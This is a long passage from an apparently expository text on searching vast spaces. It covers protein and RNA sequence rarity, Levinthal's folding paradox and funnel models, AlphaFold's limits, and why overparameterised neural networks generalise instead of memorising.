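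They did this with two libraries of about 100 million sequences each. The first encoded a fairly natural mixture of amino acids and yielded 358 protective genes, or about 1 in 280,000. The second used only nine amino acids, with a bias towards water-repelling ones, and yielded 4,516, or about 1 in 22,000. Changing the amino acid mixture therefore made protective genes more than ten times as common.

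These genes could protect the bacterium by simple means. The first four that Frumkin and colleagues studied in detail triggered the bacterium's existing stress response, which coated the cell in slime and made it harder for the virus to attach. When the researchers disabled that response and screened both libraries again, they found only four protective genes, or about 1 in 50 million. All four reduced the number of surface molecules that the virus attaches to, and at least two seemed to work as RNA, without making a protein.

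The results show that a new gene can be useful without encoding a good enzyme, because its product can act on machinery the cell already has. They don't contradict Axe, since none of these genes encodes anything like β-lactamase. Frumkin and colleagues caution that their bacteria lived in laboratory conditions and that natural genomes don't sample sequences evenly.

Before life began, there were no cells with useful machinery, and Maynard Smith had set the problem of life's origin aside. Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, has used a version of Axe's estimate to argue that the first proteins could not have arisen by chance. He adds factors for getting the chemical bonds and the mirror-image forms of the amino acids right, which brings the odds to 1 in 10^164. He allows 10^140 attempts, the product of the number of particles in the observable universe, the number of seconds since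 the Big Bang and the greatest possible number of interactions per second.

Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, replies that the first working molecules were probably short RNAs. One known RNA that can copy RNA has only 45 bases, and there are 4^45, or about 10^27, sequences of that length. Many different sequences can do the same job. Higgs and colleagues estimate that some kinds of catalytic RNA occur once in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences. Laboratory searches start with about 10^15 sequences, so a test tube should contain hundreds of these RNAs, and researchers do find them. This answers the claim that working sequences are too rare to arise by chance. It doesn't explain how they were first copied, and Higgs says nobody has yet shown RNA replicating over many generations without enzymes.

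### Rare sequences can still be neighbours

Maynard Smith's argument implies that working proteins can be very rare among all possible sequences and still be connected by single changes that preserve function. Biologists call such a connected set a neutral network. There are about 10^195 possible chains of 150 amino acids, so even if only 1 in 10^77 works, as Axe estimated, there would be about 10^118 working chains.

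RNA shows most clearly how such a network arises. It is a chain built from four kinds of bases, A, C, G and U, and it folds when bases in one part of the chain pair with bases in another. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G pairs with U more weakly. Of the 16 possible ordered combinations, 6 can pair, so two random bases can pair with probability 3/8. *Principles of in vitro selection of ribozymes from random sequence libraries* uses this probability to estimate how many sequences fit a given shape.

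An RNA of 30 bases can fold into a hairpin, with ten pairs forming the stem and ten unpaired bases forming the loop. The probability that a random sequence can form all ten pairs is (3/8)^10, or about 1 in 18,000. There are about 10^18 sequences of 30 bases, so about 6 × 10^13 of them could form this hairpin, although some would fold into a more stable shape instead.

Suppose one of the pairs in the stem is G–C. Changing the C to U gives G–U, which still pairs. Changing the G to A then gives A–U. Both bases have now changed without the pair ever breaking. Bases in the loop that have no function of their own can change freely, as long as the changes don't create a competing fold. After enough of these steps, the sequence may have little in common with the original, though it has kept the same shape throughout.

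No series of single changes can turn G–C into C–G without temporarily breaking the pair, so a network can split into separate parts if the molecule doesn't work while the pair is broken.

Selection on shape alone doesn't oppose these moves, so a population can drift along the network. This helps it find new functions because each sequence on the network has different neighbours. An RNA of 30 bases has only 90 sequences one change away, but a population that drifts widely comes within one change of far more.

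Knowing a molecule's structure also helps people search for working sequences. *Using structured libraries, selection, and machine learning* tested this on a DNA molecule that produces fluorescence. Active sequences were about 40 times as common in a library whose changes fit the molecule's known structure as in one made by random mutation.

Proteins fold by more complicated rules, but they can also change a great deal and keep working. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* cites a survey by Ferrada and colleagues in which two proteins with the same structure or function typically differed in at least 55% of their amino acids, which would be more than 80 differences in a chain of 150. Some pairs may have evolved separately, so a shared structure does not prove that a path of working proteins connects them.

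The β-lactamase experiments that Miller uses to argue for extreme rarity give more direct evidence. When the experimenters removed the broken enzymes after every round of mutation, the share of new changes that the survivors tolerated fell to about a third and then levelled off. A protein of 263 amino acids has almost 5,000 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid. If a third of them work, that is over 1,600, while Maynard Smith's criterion (fN greater than 1) requires only more than one. A population that discards its failures at every step never has to beat the combined odds of 150 changes in a row, even though multiplying one-third by itself 150 times gives a tiny fraction of the whole space.

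This shows that β-lactamase can change a lot and remain β-lactamase, but it doesn't show a route to an enzyme with a new function. Miller accepts that evolution would need to explore only a minute part of the space if a continuous path of working sequences existed. He still doubts whether such paths connect very different proteins, and no estimate of the target fraction can resolve that.

### Mutation produces simple shapes more often

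Mutation also doesn't sample shapes evenly, even if it samples sequences evenly, because some shapes can be produced by vastly more genes than others.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain why with another typing monkey. A monkey at an ordinary typewriter with M keys has a 1 in M^1,000 chance of typing "01" 500 times in a row. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the same output by typing a 21-character instruction, which has a 1 in M^21 chance. Patterns with short descriptions therefore come up far more often than patterns that need long ones.

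Dingle, Camargo and Louis had turned this idea into a formula in 2018. For many systems that convert inputs into outputs, the probability P of getting a particular output from a random input satisfies

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K measures the output's complexity, usually by how far a computer can compress its description, and a and b are constants for the system. As K rises, the highest possible probability falls exponentially. A simple output can still be rare, because the formula only sets a ceiling, but random inputs mostly produce outputs near the ceiling.

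Johnston and colleagues tested the consequences for evolution in a model of proteins that assemble into larger structures. Each genome described a set of square tiles and which sides would stick together, and the tiles assembled into a flat shape. The simulation gave top fitness to all 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles, only 17 of which look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 are just over a millionth of the total, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. That is about 230,000 times their share of the space, or nearly 18 bits of active information.

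Selection can't account for this preference, since all 16-tile shapes were equally fit. A symmetrical shape reuses the same few connections, so fewer parts of the genome have to be exactly right and more genomes produce it. Mutation therefore keeps producing it, while most other shapes never appear.

Natural RNA has a similar bias. An RNA of 30 bases has about 3 million possible folding patterns. Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them among 40,554 natural sequences in a database, and these tended to be the simpler ones. When they generated random sequences and predicted how those would fold, the patterns that were common also tended to be common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For RNAs of 100 bases, sorted into broad classes of shape, the correlation was 0.92. Selection still plays a part, but it acts on the forms that mutation produces, and mutation produces some of them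 far more often than others.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same preference for simple forms in Dawkins's biomorphs. This bias makes a tiny target easier to hit only if the target is simple. If a job needs an irregular shape with no short description, the bias makes that shape harder to find than if all shapes were equally likely. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that many genes influence, where mutation may produce variation more evenly in every direction.

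## How proteins fold without trying every shape

Most proteins work only after their chain of amino acids has folded into a particular shape. Here the sequence is fixed, and the search is among the shapes that one chain can take. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that some small proteins can unfold in a test tube and refold without help from the cell. So whatever guides the search must lie in the chain and the liquid around it.

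### Levinthal's arithmetic

In *How to Fold Graciously*, a talk that survives in another scientist's notes, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) estimated how many configurations a protein of 150 amino acids could take. Many of its parts are rigid, but about 450 angles can still vary, 300 of them rotations. Levinthal put the number of possible configurations at 10^300. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would give that number. Real proteins fold in a few seconds, and he estimated that a chain could try at most about 10^8 configurations in that time.

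Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random, not that folding was impossible or mysterious. He suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then determine how the rest folds. Unlike Eden, he looked for the explanation in ordinary chemistry rather than new natural laws.

Other scientists later named the puzzle Levinthal's paradox. Zwanzig and colleagues noticed that the 1968 paper most people cite for it doesn't mention the puzzle.

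Levinthal also drew a more doubtful conclusion. If a protein can't try every shape, he argued, it need not end up in the one with the lowest energy, and might settle in any energy well deep enough to hold it. His evidence came from an enzyme that refolded fastest at 37 °C but, once formed, stayed intact up to 90 °C. A mutant refolded only below 37 °C and was just as stable afterwards. So a structure can survive at temperatures where it cannot form. But the slow step turned out to be joining the enzyme's two halves, so the experiments are better evidence about assembly than about folding.

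### A small bias in every bond

Zwanzig and colleagues asked how much guidance a chain would need to fold. Their model protein has N + 1 amino acids joined by N bonds. A bond is correct if it has the arrangement found in the folded protein, and it can be incorrect in v ways. Each bond changes independently, from correct to incorrect at a rate k0 and from incorrect to correct at a rate k1. They took the idea from Dawkins's weasel example, but in their model a correct bond can become incorrect again, unlike a locked letter.

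An incorrect bond costs an energy U. The ratio of the two rates is then

K = k0/k1 = v·e^(−U/kT),

where kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion at temperature T. Raising the penalty U lowers K, so correct bonds last longer.

Over a long time, each bond is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so all N are correct together for a fraction 1/(1 + K)^N. Each visit to the fully correct state lasts about 1/(N·k0) on average, because any of the N bonds can end it. For such short visits to add up to that fraction, they must come about once in every

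τ ≈ (1/(N·k0)) × (1 + K)^N.

The chain also takes about this long, on average, to first reach the correct state, almost regardless of where it starts.

Zwanzig and colleagues set v = 2 and let each incorrect bond come right a billion times a second. The formula then gives these times:

| Bonds | Energy penalty | K | Average folding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2 | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 100 | 2kT | 0.27 | 0.9 seconds |
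| 200 | 2kT | 0.27 | 375 years |

The first two rows have the same number of possible shapes, 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, but the penalty changes how probable each shape is. Without a penalty, every shape is equally likely, so the chain is in the correct one for about one part in 5 × 10^47 of the time. With a penalty of 2kT, that rises to about one part in 25 billion, an advantage of about 124 bits. If correct bonds never came loose, as in the letter-locking program, a chain of 100 bonds would fold in about five billionths of a second.

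### What independent bonds leave out

With the penalty, the formula raises 1.27 instead of 3 to the power N, but the time still grows exponentially. Doubling the chain's length therefore increases the time from under a second to 375 years.

The penalty is also larger than it looks. After allowing for the two ways of being wrong, it favours each correct bond by about 1.3kT, or 131kT over 100 bonds. Real proteins are much less stable. In *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory*, Plotkin and Onuchic (2002) analysed barnase, a bacterial enzyme of about 110 amino acids. Its folded state is more stable than its unfolded state by only about 20kT in total, or 0.18kT per amino acid. If the amino acids moved independently with a preference this small, barnase would take about a billion years to fold. Even then, only about 60 of its 110 amino acids would be in place at any moment,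 which is probably too few for it to work.

Small proteins also tend to fold completely or not at all. At the temperature where the folded and unfolded states are equally stable, nearly every molecule is in one state or the other. If bonds formed independently, most molecules would be about half folded. According to the protein folding entry in Encyclopedia, an online reference work, funnel models of Zwanzig's type cannot explain both this behaviour and fast folding at that temperature.

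The entry gives a 1997 alternative by Alexei Finkelstein and Azat Badretdinov, in which amino acids stabilise one another. A compact folded region grows inside the loose chain, as a crystal grows in a liquid. Amino acids at the region's boundary lack some of their contacts, which raises the chain's energy. This increase is largest when about half the chain has folded. For a chain of L amino acids, the boundary then contains about L^(2/3) amino acids, because the surface of a ball grows as the two-thirds power of its volume.

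For a protein of 100 amino acids, that makes about 22 at the boundary. Each loses about a quarter of its contacts, and a full set of contacts is worth about 2kT, so the barrier is about 11kT. The folded region takes about 10 nanoseconds to grow by one amino acid. Multiplying this time by e^11 gives a folding time of about half a millisecond.

Loops that stick out of the folded region can raise the barrier, so in theory folding can take anywhere from that figure to several days. Under normal conditions in the body, where the folded state is more stable, these times fall by a factor of about 100. For a chain of 200 amino acids the lower figure rises only to about 0.3 seconds.

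Measured folding times for 107 proteins and protein domains fall within the range the theory allows. This is a loose test because the range is wide for any given length, but the theory has only two inputs, both taken from experiments, and no adjustable parameters.

### Golf courses and funnels

Physicists describe folding with an energy landscape, in which each point represents a shape of the protein and its height is the energy of that shape. In *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, Dill and Chan (1997) drew the landscape implied by Levinthal's arithmetic as a flat golf course with a single hole. Because the ground around the hole is flat, nothing directs a randomly rolling ball toward it.

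Levinthal himself proposed that proteins fold along a pathway, a definite series of steps leading to the final shape. Dill and Chan compared this pathway to a gutter across the golf course. They objected that an unfolded protein has no single starting point. Different molecules of the same protein start at points spread over nearly the whole landscape, and a gutter from one place doesn't explain how all the others reach the hole.

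In the funnel model, a protein chain's energy falls and fewer shapes remain open to it as it makes favourable contacts, such as those between water-repelling amino acids. Molecules can start in any shape and take different routes to the same folded shape, like skiers coming down different sides of a valley. Real funnels can have bumps and side valleys where a molecule gets stuck for a while. On this view, the paradox was never a real problem, because it came from assuming a flat energy landscape.

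The funnel illustrates a solution to the paradox but does not explain where the slope comes from. Dill and Chan admitted that their drawings were artists' impressions, and that no theory could yet compute how a protein such as lysozyme folds. In *The Levinthal paradox* (1997), the chemist Martin Karplus wrote that the task was now to explain how the energy bias extends far enough from the final shape to guide the chain.

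Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes had offered a general answer in the late 1980s. A chain is "frustrated" when its interactions conflict, for example when bringing together two amino acids that attract each other also forces together two that don't. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues explain in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* that heavy frustration makes the energy landscape rugged, with many deep valleys that have about the same energy but completely different shapes. Each valley has only a small funnel leading to it. Natural proteins are "minimally frustrated", meaning that their interactions mostly agree, so a contact that lowers the energy usually belongs to the final shape. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Plotkin and Onuchic estimated that a typical protein's final shape needs only about 10% more stabilising energy than the best shape available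 to a scrambled version of the same chain.

Computer simulations showed that this kind of bias can be enough. Karplus describes an experiment with 200 random chains of 27 beads on a three-dimensional grid. Each chain had about 10^16 possible configurations, yet at least 30 of the chains reached their lowest-energy shape in about 5 × 10^7 steps. Because the sequences were random, enough bias can arise without selection, at least in very short, simple chains.

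The funnel's main rival, the foldon model, is closer to Levinthal's original idea. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, in which groups of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold as units in a fixed order. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that replace some of a protein's hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form, and let the protein refold while the deuterium can escape. Parts that fold early keep more of their deuterium, so weighing fragments of the protein shows the order in which they folded. The protein cytochrome c went through the same intermediate stages in the same order every time, and ribonuclease H gave similar results.

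Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved. The experiments measure large populations of molecules, so they may not show what each molecule does, and they cover only a few proteins. But the case against random search doesn't depend on whether proteins fold by many routes or one, because in both models early contacts guide later ones.

### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

In the early 1990s computer scientists seemed to strengthen the paradox by proving that finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. Nobody knows a reliably fast method for any NP-hard problem, such as the travelling salesman's search for the shortest round trip, and most researchers believe that none exists. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

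Bryngelson and colleagues accepted that this limit probably applies to nature as well as to computers. If so, some amino acid sequences cannot reach their lowest-energy shape in any reasonable time. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that most sequences are hard, let alone the ones found in living things. Evolution could have avoided the hard sequences and kept those that fold easily. Bryngelson and colleagues compared this to an airline that avoids a difficult routing problem by flying everything through a hub. Natural proteins might instead settle into a shape that isn't quite the lowest in energy, as Levinthal suspected. The NP-hardness proof doesn't show which of these happened.

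The proof also relies on interactions between distant parts of the chain. Karplus notes that the problem would not be NP-hard if each amino acid could find its place independently. Zwanzig's model leaves out these interactions, which make the general problem hard, so its fast folding does not answer the NP-hardness results. Minimal frustration is a better answer because it includes the distant interactions, most of which favor the same shape.

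NP-hardness concerns how the time needed grows with chain length, so we can infer little from it about a chain of 100 amino acids. Under the boundary theory, folding time still grows faster than any fixed power of the length, but it starts from such a small value that ordinary proteins fold quickly. Chains longer than about 450 amino acids would take too long to fold as a single compact ball, so the theory predicts that large proteins are far from spherical or consist of several parts that fold separately.

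Most random sequences probably lack this advantage. Levinthal asked whether a random sequence of 150 amino acids must have a unique fold, and answered "Probably not." By the mid-1990s, experiments on random and designed sequences supported him. Bryngelson and colleagues report that sequences usually had several folded structures and that only a small fraction folded reliably. Plotkin and Onuchic estimated that if a protein with a rugged, unbiased landscape fell into one of its valleys at random, only about one molecule in a thousand would end up in the right shape.

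The guidance that lets a protein fold much faster than Levinthal's estimate for a random search depends on its amino acid sequence. Not every sequence provides this guidance, so natural selection had to find ones that do.

### What AlphaFold settled

Karplus distinguished two protein folding problems: predicting the final shape from the sequence, and explaining how the chain reaches that shape. Solving the second would solve the first, but he expected methods based on known structures to solve the first sooner.

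AlphaFold, an artificial intelligence system from Google DeepMind, learned from large databases of protein sequences and experimentally determined structures. It predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment could measure it. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Harvard Medicine, 2024). More than 214 million proteins now have predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experiments had determined.

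AlphaFold also finds a protein's shape without trying every possibility, but not necessarily in the way the protein does. Physical forces guide a protein as it folds, while AlphaFold uses patterns from a great many known structures, without needing to simulate those forces. Its success therefore shows that a sequence contains enough information to identify the final shape, given what biologists already know about other proteins, but it doesn't show how the chain reaches that shape.

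The *Encyclopedia* entry says that physics has solved the question of how proteins fold, while Bustamante and colleagues call it a central unsolved problem, but they mean different questions. Physicists can explain why folding takes seconds and not longer than the age of the universe, which was Levinthal's puzzle. Nobody has general rules for working out from a sequence what route its chain will take, or why some mutations make folding go wrong.

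Researchers have tested whether AlphaFold and similar programs learned how proteins fold as well as their final shapes. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* examined eight of these programs on 170 proteins, some of which fold in a single step while others pass through intermediate stages. The researchers checked whether the contacts in each program's provisional structures formed all at once or in stages. Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*. The programs scored between 0.56 and 0.675 at telling the two kinds of protein apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A rule based only on the length of the chain scored 0.739.

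This was a harsh test, because nobody had designed the programs' provisional structures to represent real stages of folding. Wells and colleagues ran a more direct test. Many proteins start to fold while the cell is still building them, and experiments have captured a few of these partial structures. The researchers gave AlphaFold2 the corresponding partial sequences. It did well on the finished proteins, with similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.96 (a score above 0.5 means the same overall fold). But it got the overall fold wrong for nine of the 11 unfinished structures and barely right for the other two. The test covered only four proteins, because hardly any other experimental structures of this kind exist.

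Evidence also suggests that AlphaFold2 learned more than final shapes. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened and slightly blurred the program's internal numerical settings to see how its predictions broke down. For the small protein ubiquitin, the contacts broke in the same order as in decades of laboratory experiments. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains, so not just any damage would produce that order.

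Two other proteins gave less encouraging results. KaiB can switch between two folds, and the damaged program never found the one that AlphaFold2 normally misses. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, five versions of the program gave five different predictions. Mehta makes no claim about the order of events. The ubiquitin result suggests that AlphaFold2 contains information about which parts of that protein are most stable. This is related to the folding route but different from it.

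*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) found a similar mixture in Boltz-2, a program of the same type as the newer AlphaFold 3. These programs turn random noise into a protein structure, and each run can give a different one. The runs are independent, so searching for a rare shape is again blind sampling.

Hasyim avoided this problem by making small changes to earlier runs, steering away from shapes that had already come up, and correcting the final probabilities for the steering. In a simple test case with a known answer, this raised the share of samples in the rare region from about 0.1% to 8%. Hasyim then applied the method to Boltz-2 and found physically reasonable changes of shape, but Boltz-2 too strongly favoured structures like those in its training data. Hasyim concluded that Boltz-2 had both learned some physics and memorised examples.

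A newer approach trains a program on the folding process itself. In *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FoldScape on about a million shapes from simulations of 10,000 proteins. The program takes a sequence and a stage of folding and generates shapes for that stage. In a comparison on 20 proteins, its shapes covered about 72% of the range from unfolded to folded, measured by the fraction of the folded structure's contacts present. Repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 covered about 5%, as expected of a program designed to give the finished structure.

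FoldScape can be no more realistic than its simulations. Some pulled proteins apart by their ends, much faster than laboratory experiments do. The others used a simplified model in which two amino acids attract each other only if they touch in the final structure, which AlphaFold had already predicted. In such a model, nearly every contact that lowers the energy is correct, so a funnel was built into these simulations.

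## Neural networks that were expected to memorise

AlphaFold is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers usually train such a program by gradient descent. They start from random parameters and change them in many small steps, each of which should reduce the errors on a set of training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step. The trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning it also does well on cases outside the training set. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and before the rise of deep learning many researchers expected such networks to overfit, which means to memorise the examples and fail on everything else.

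Curve fitting shows why. Take ten data points at x1, x2, …, x10 and a polynomial that passes through all of them. Now add

c(x − x1)(x − x2)…(x − x10).

This term is zero at every data point, so the new curve also fits perfectly for any value of c. These infinitely many curves disagree everywhere except at the data points, and most are useless for prediction.

Statistical learning theory gave the worry a formal basis. It guarantees that success on the training data will carry over to new data only if the model is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean a flexible model must fail. Many statisticians nevertheless took a perfect fit as a warning sign.

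### Adding four-digit numbers

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quantifies the old worry about memorisation while criticising a similar argument about AI systems that scheme. Its example, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), is a small network trained to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999.

There are 10^8 pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Call any rule that assigns one of those sums to every pair, rightly or wrongly, a function. There are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those still leaves

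19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition.

Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these functions would get more than half of the other problems right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. We can estimate it using logarithms. With n problems left, there are 2^n ways to choose which ones a function gets right, and the probability of getting any particular half right is 19,999^(−n/2). The share is therefore at most about 2^n × 19,999^(−n/2), or roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

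The network still generalised. Caballero and colleagues averaged its loss, a measure of error, on new problems over hundreds of training runs. Once the training set passed about 415 problems, performance on new ones improved much more steeply as the set grew. Even 992 problems are only about one in 100,000 of those possible.

The calculation is misleading because it gives every function equal weight, which makes learning impossible by assumption. With equal weighting, every possible answer to an unseen problem is equally common among the functions that fit the training data. More training data doesn't change this, so the same reasoning would rule out learning addition from 90 million examples.

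It also counts functions that this network could never produce. Belrose and Pope note that an arbitrary function takes about 179 megabytes to write down. The settings that Caballero and colleagues list imply about 200,000 parameters, which fit in less than one megabyte, so the network can produce only a tiny fraction of the 10^430,096,561 functions.

The puzzle remains, because the 992 answers contain only about 14,000 bits of information, while the parameters can hold more than six million. The network could easily have memorised the answers and produced nonsense elsewhere. The researchers did give it some help in generalising by using weight decay, a technique that discourages large parameters, and by presenting the numbers as digits, which makes the regularities of addition easier to find.

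### Bad solutions exist

Neural networks that generalise well can also memorise, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, and replaced the training labels with random ones. This left no pattern to learn, yet SGD fitted the random labels perfectly without any change to its settings. The error on new images was close to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same kinds of network generalised well.

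The experiment also counts against a subtler explanation, that SGD can only reach a small set of well-behaved functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that SGD should then have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three standard techniques for preventing overfitting, including weight decay, and the networks did only slightly worse on new images.

Experiments with random labels don't show whether bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new images, exist when the labels are correct. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Tom Goldstein's group looked for them by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The resulting networks fitted the real training data almost perfectly. In a task with two classes, they scored below 53% on new images, where guessing scores 50% and ordinary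 training scored 98.5%. The researchers found such solutions close to every point they checked along SGD's path.

Ordinary training therefore avoids bad solutions that are available and nearby. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in how much of this they attribute to the network's design and how much to gradient descent.

### Random parameters favour simple functions

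Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that neural networks have the same kind of bias as the typing monkey whose keystrokes run as a program. Drawing a network's parameters at random produces simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

A single artificial neuron shows how this can happen. The neuron has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when ax + by + c is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, so equal weighting would give each a probability of about 6%. But when the parameters a, b and c are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probabilities are far from equal. The two constant functions, always 0 and always 1, together come up 54% of the time. The function that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 comes up 2% of the time, and the two that test whether the inputs are equal or different never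 come up.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether SGD inherits this bias. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data from different random starting points, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They recorded each network's answers on a test set and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. If SGD inherits the bias, these frequencies should match those for random parameters that happen to fit the data, and they almost did. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues described the bias as a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

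*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves part of this account. It considers the "dumbest possible" way to train a network, picking its parameters at random from all the settings that fit the training data, and shows that the resulting network generalises if a much smaller network could also explain the data.

Suppose the large network has 100 neurons in each layer, but five per layer are enough. The other 95 can be switched off, because a standard neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Of the 10,000 connections between one layer and the next, 9,500 start from neurons that are off. These carry only zeros, so they can have any strength without affecting the result. Only the other 500 have to be close to particular values. One small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous number of settings of the large network.

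The training data remove the competitors. A setting that is wrong on a fraction t of all cases fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)^n, which is at most e^(−tn). Let the small network have width w (neurons per layer), and let the large one have width W and depth D (number of layers). The good settings make up at least about q^(−wWD) of the space, where q reflects how precisely each constrained connection must be set. This fraction is minute, but it stays fixed as examples accumulate, while the bad settings that survive become exponentially rarer. The good ones dominate once

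tn > wWD × ln q.

The likely error rate is therefore about wWD × ln q divided by n. The target can fill a tiny fraction of the whole space as long as it fills most of what remains after training. The theorem still holds if some training labels are wrong, but its guarantee is weaker.

Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic, since nobody could carry it out for a large network. The rule is still useful because it has no clever optimiser, so the generalisation it produces must come from the network's design and the data.

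### How much room good solutions take up

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the related volume hypothesis in 2022. Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The hypothesis is that, among the points that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more volume than those that don't. Small differences in width produce huge differences in volume in such a space. A region twice as wide in every direction has 2^N times the volume, where N is the number of parameters. With only 1,000 parameters, that factor is about 10^301.

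Chiang and colleagues tested this with Guess and Check, which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

Guess and Check is hopeless for larger networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They moved away from its trained parameters in many random directions and measured how far they could go before its predictions changed noticeably. From these distances they estimated the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost the same, and found that random initial parameters have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling in it. If each parameter contributed equally, the chance per parameter would be about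 one in 400 billion.

The figure is for one model and its near-copies, not every good language model, and the method tends to underestimate volumes. Even so, it separates why a network that fits the training data usually generalises, which volume might explain, from how training finds such a network, which volume can't explain. Gradient descent finds one by relying on partial success, since at each step it can measure which small changes reduce the error.

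Poisoned networks provide a test of the hypothesis, because they fit the data but generalise badly and so should occupy less volume. Scherlis and Belrose confirmed this for a network with 3.4 million parameters, although the poisoned version had the larger volume for much of the training. Its volume fell below the normal version's at about the point where the two began to differ sharply on new data. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the hypothesis and say that no specific version of it has enough support yet.

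Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found smaller volumes even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. In their main experiment, however, larger volumes went with worse generalisation. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A network trained on all 60,000 also fits any 600 of them, so it is a possible solution when training on only those 600. Training on the 600 never finds it, and the solutions it does find fill much more volume and generalise much worse.

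More data shrinks nearly all the regions, but the bad ones shrink faster, until the good ones are relatively large. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in several image tasks. In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and doing modular arithmetic, training sometimes found worse solutions even though better ones had more volume. They suggest that many small regions of similar quality might together have more volume than a few large ones. So volume favours good solutions only when there is enough data to rule out large bad ones.

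### What gradient descent adds

Other researchers give more credit to gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys the evidence that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others, even when the training objective does not favour them.

The simplest case has two parameters, a and b, and one training example, which requires a + b = 2. Every pair on that line fits, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). The error depends only on the sum, so gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at each step. If it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), which is the closest fitting pair to zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD converges to the smallest solution in this sense for linear models in general. Deep networks aren't linear, so it is less clear which solution SGD reaches there.

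Experiments have not settled how much this preference matters. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) tried to exclude the effects of the optimiser and attributed generalisation to the networks' structure. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) showed that SGD can also reach a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises badly, and concluded that the training method matters. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein later repeated the comparison with Guess and Check. They argued that other factors had confounded Chiang and colleagues' experiments, and found that gradient descent generalised better, especially in wide networks.

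Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) addressed the dispute in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* by proving results about simplified networks. These networks multiply several tables of numbers together to reconstruct a hidden table, which follows a simple pattern, from a limited set of measurements. As the networks get wider, Guess and Check gets worse until it does no better than ignoring the training data, whereas earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well on this problem. As the networks get deeper, Guess and Check improves until it is perfect.

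This doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang, who studied a different type of neuron and drew the parameters from a different distribution. As with Bertrand's chords, "random" parameters can mean several things, and the answer depends on which meaning a researcher chooses. Network design and gradient descent both contribute, and their shares vary with width, depth and the amount of data.

### Why simple functions are so often right

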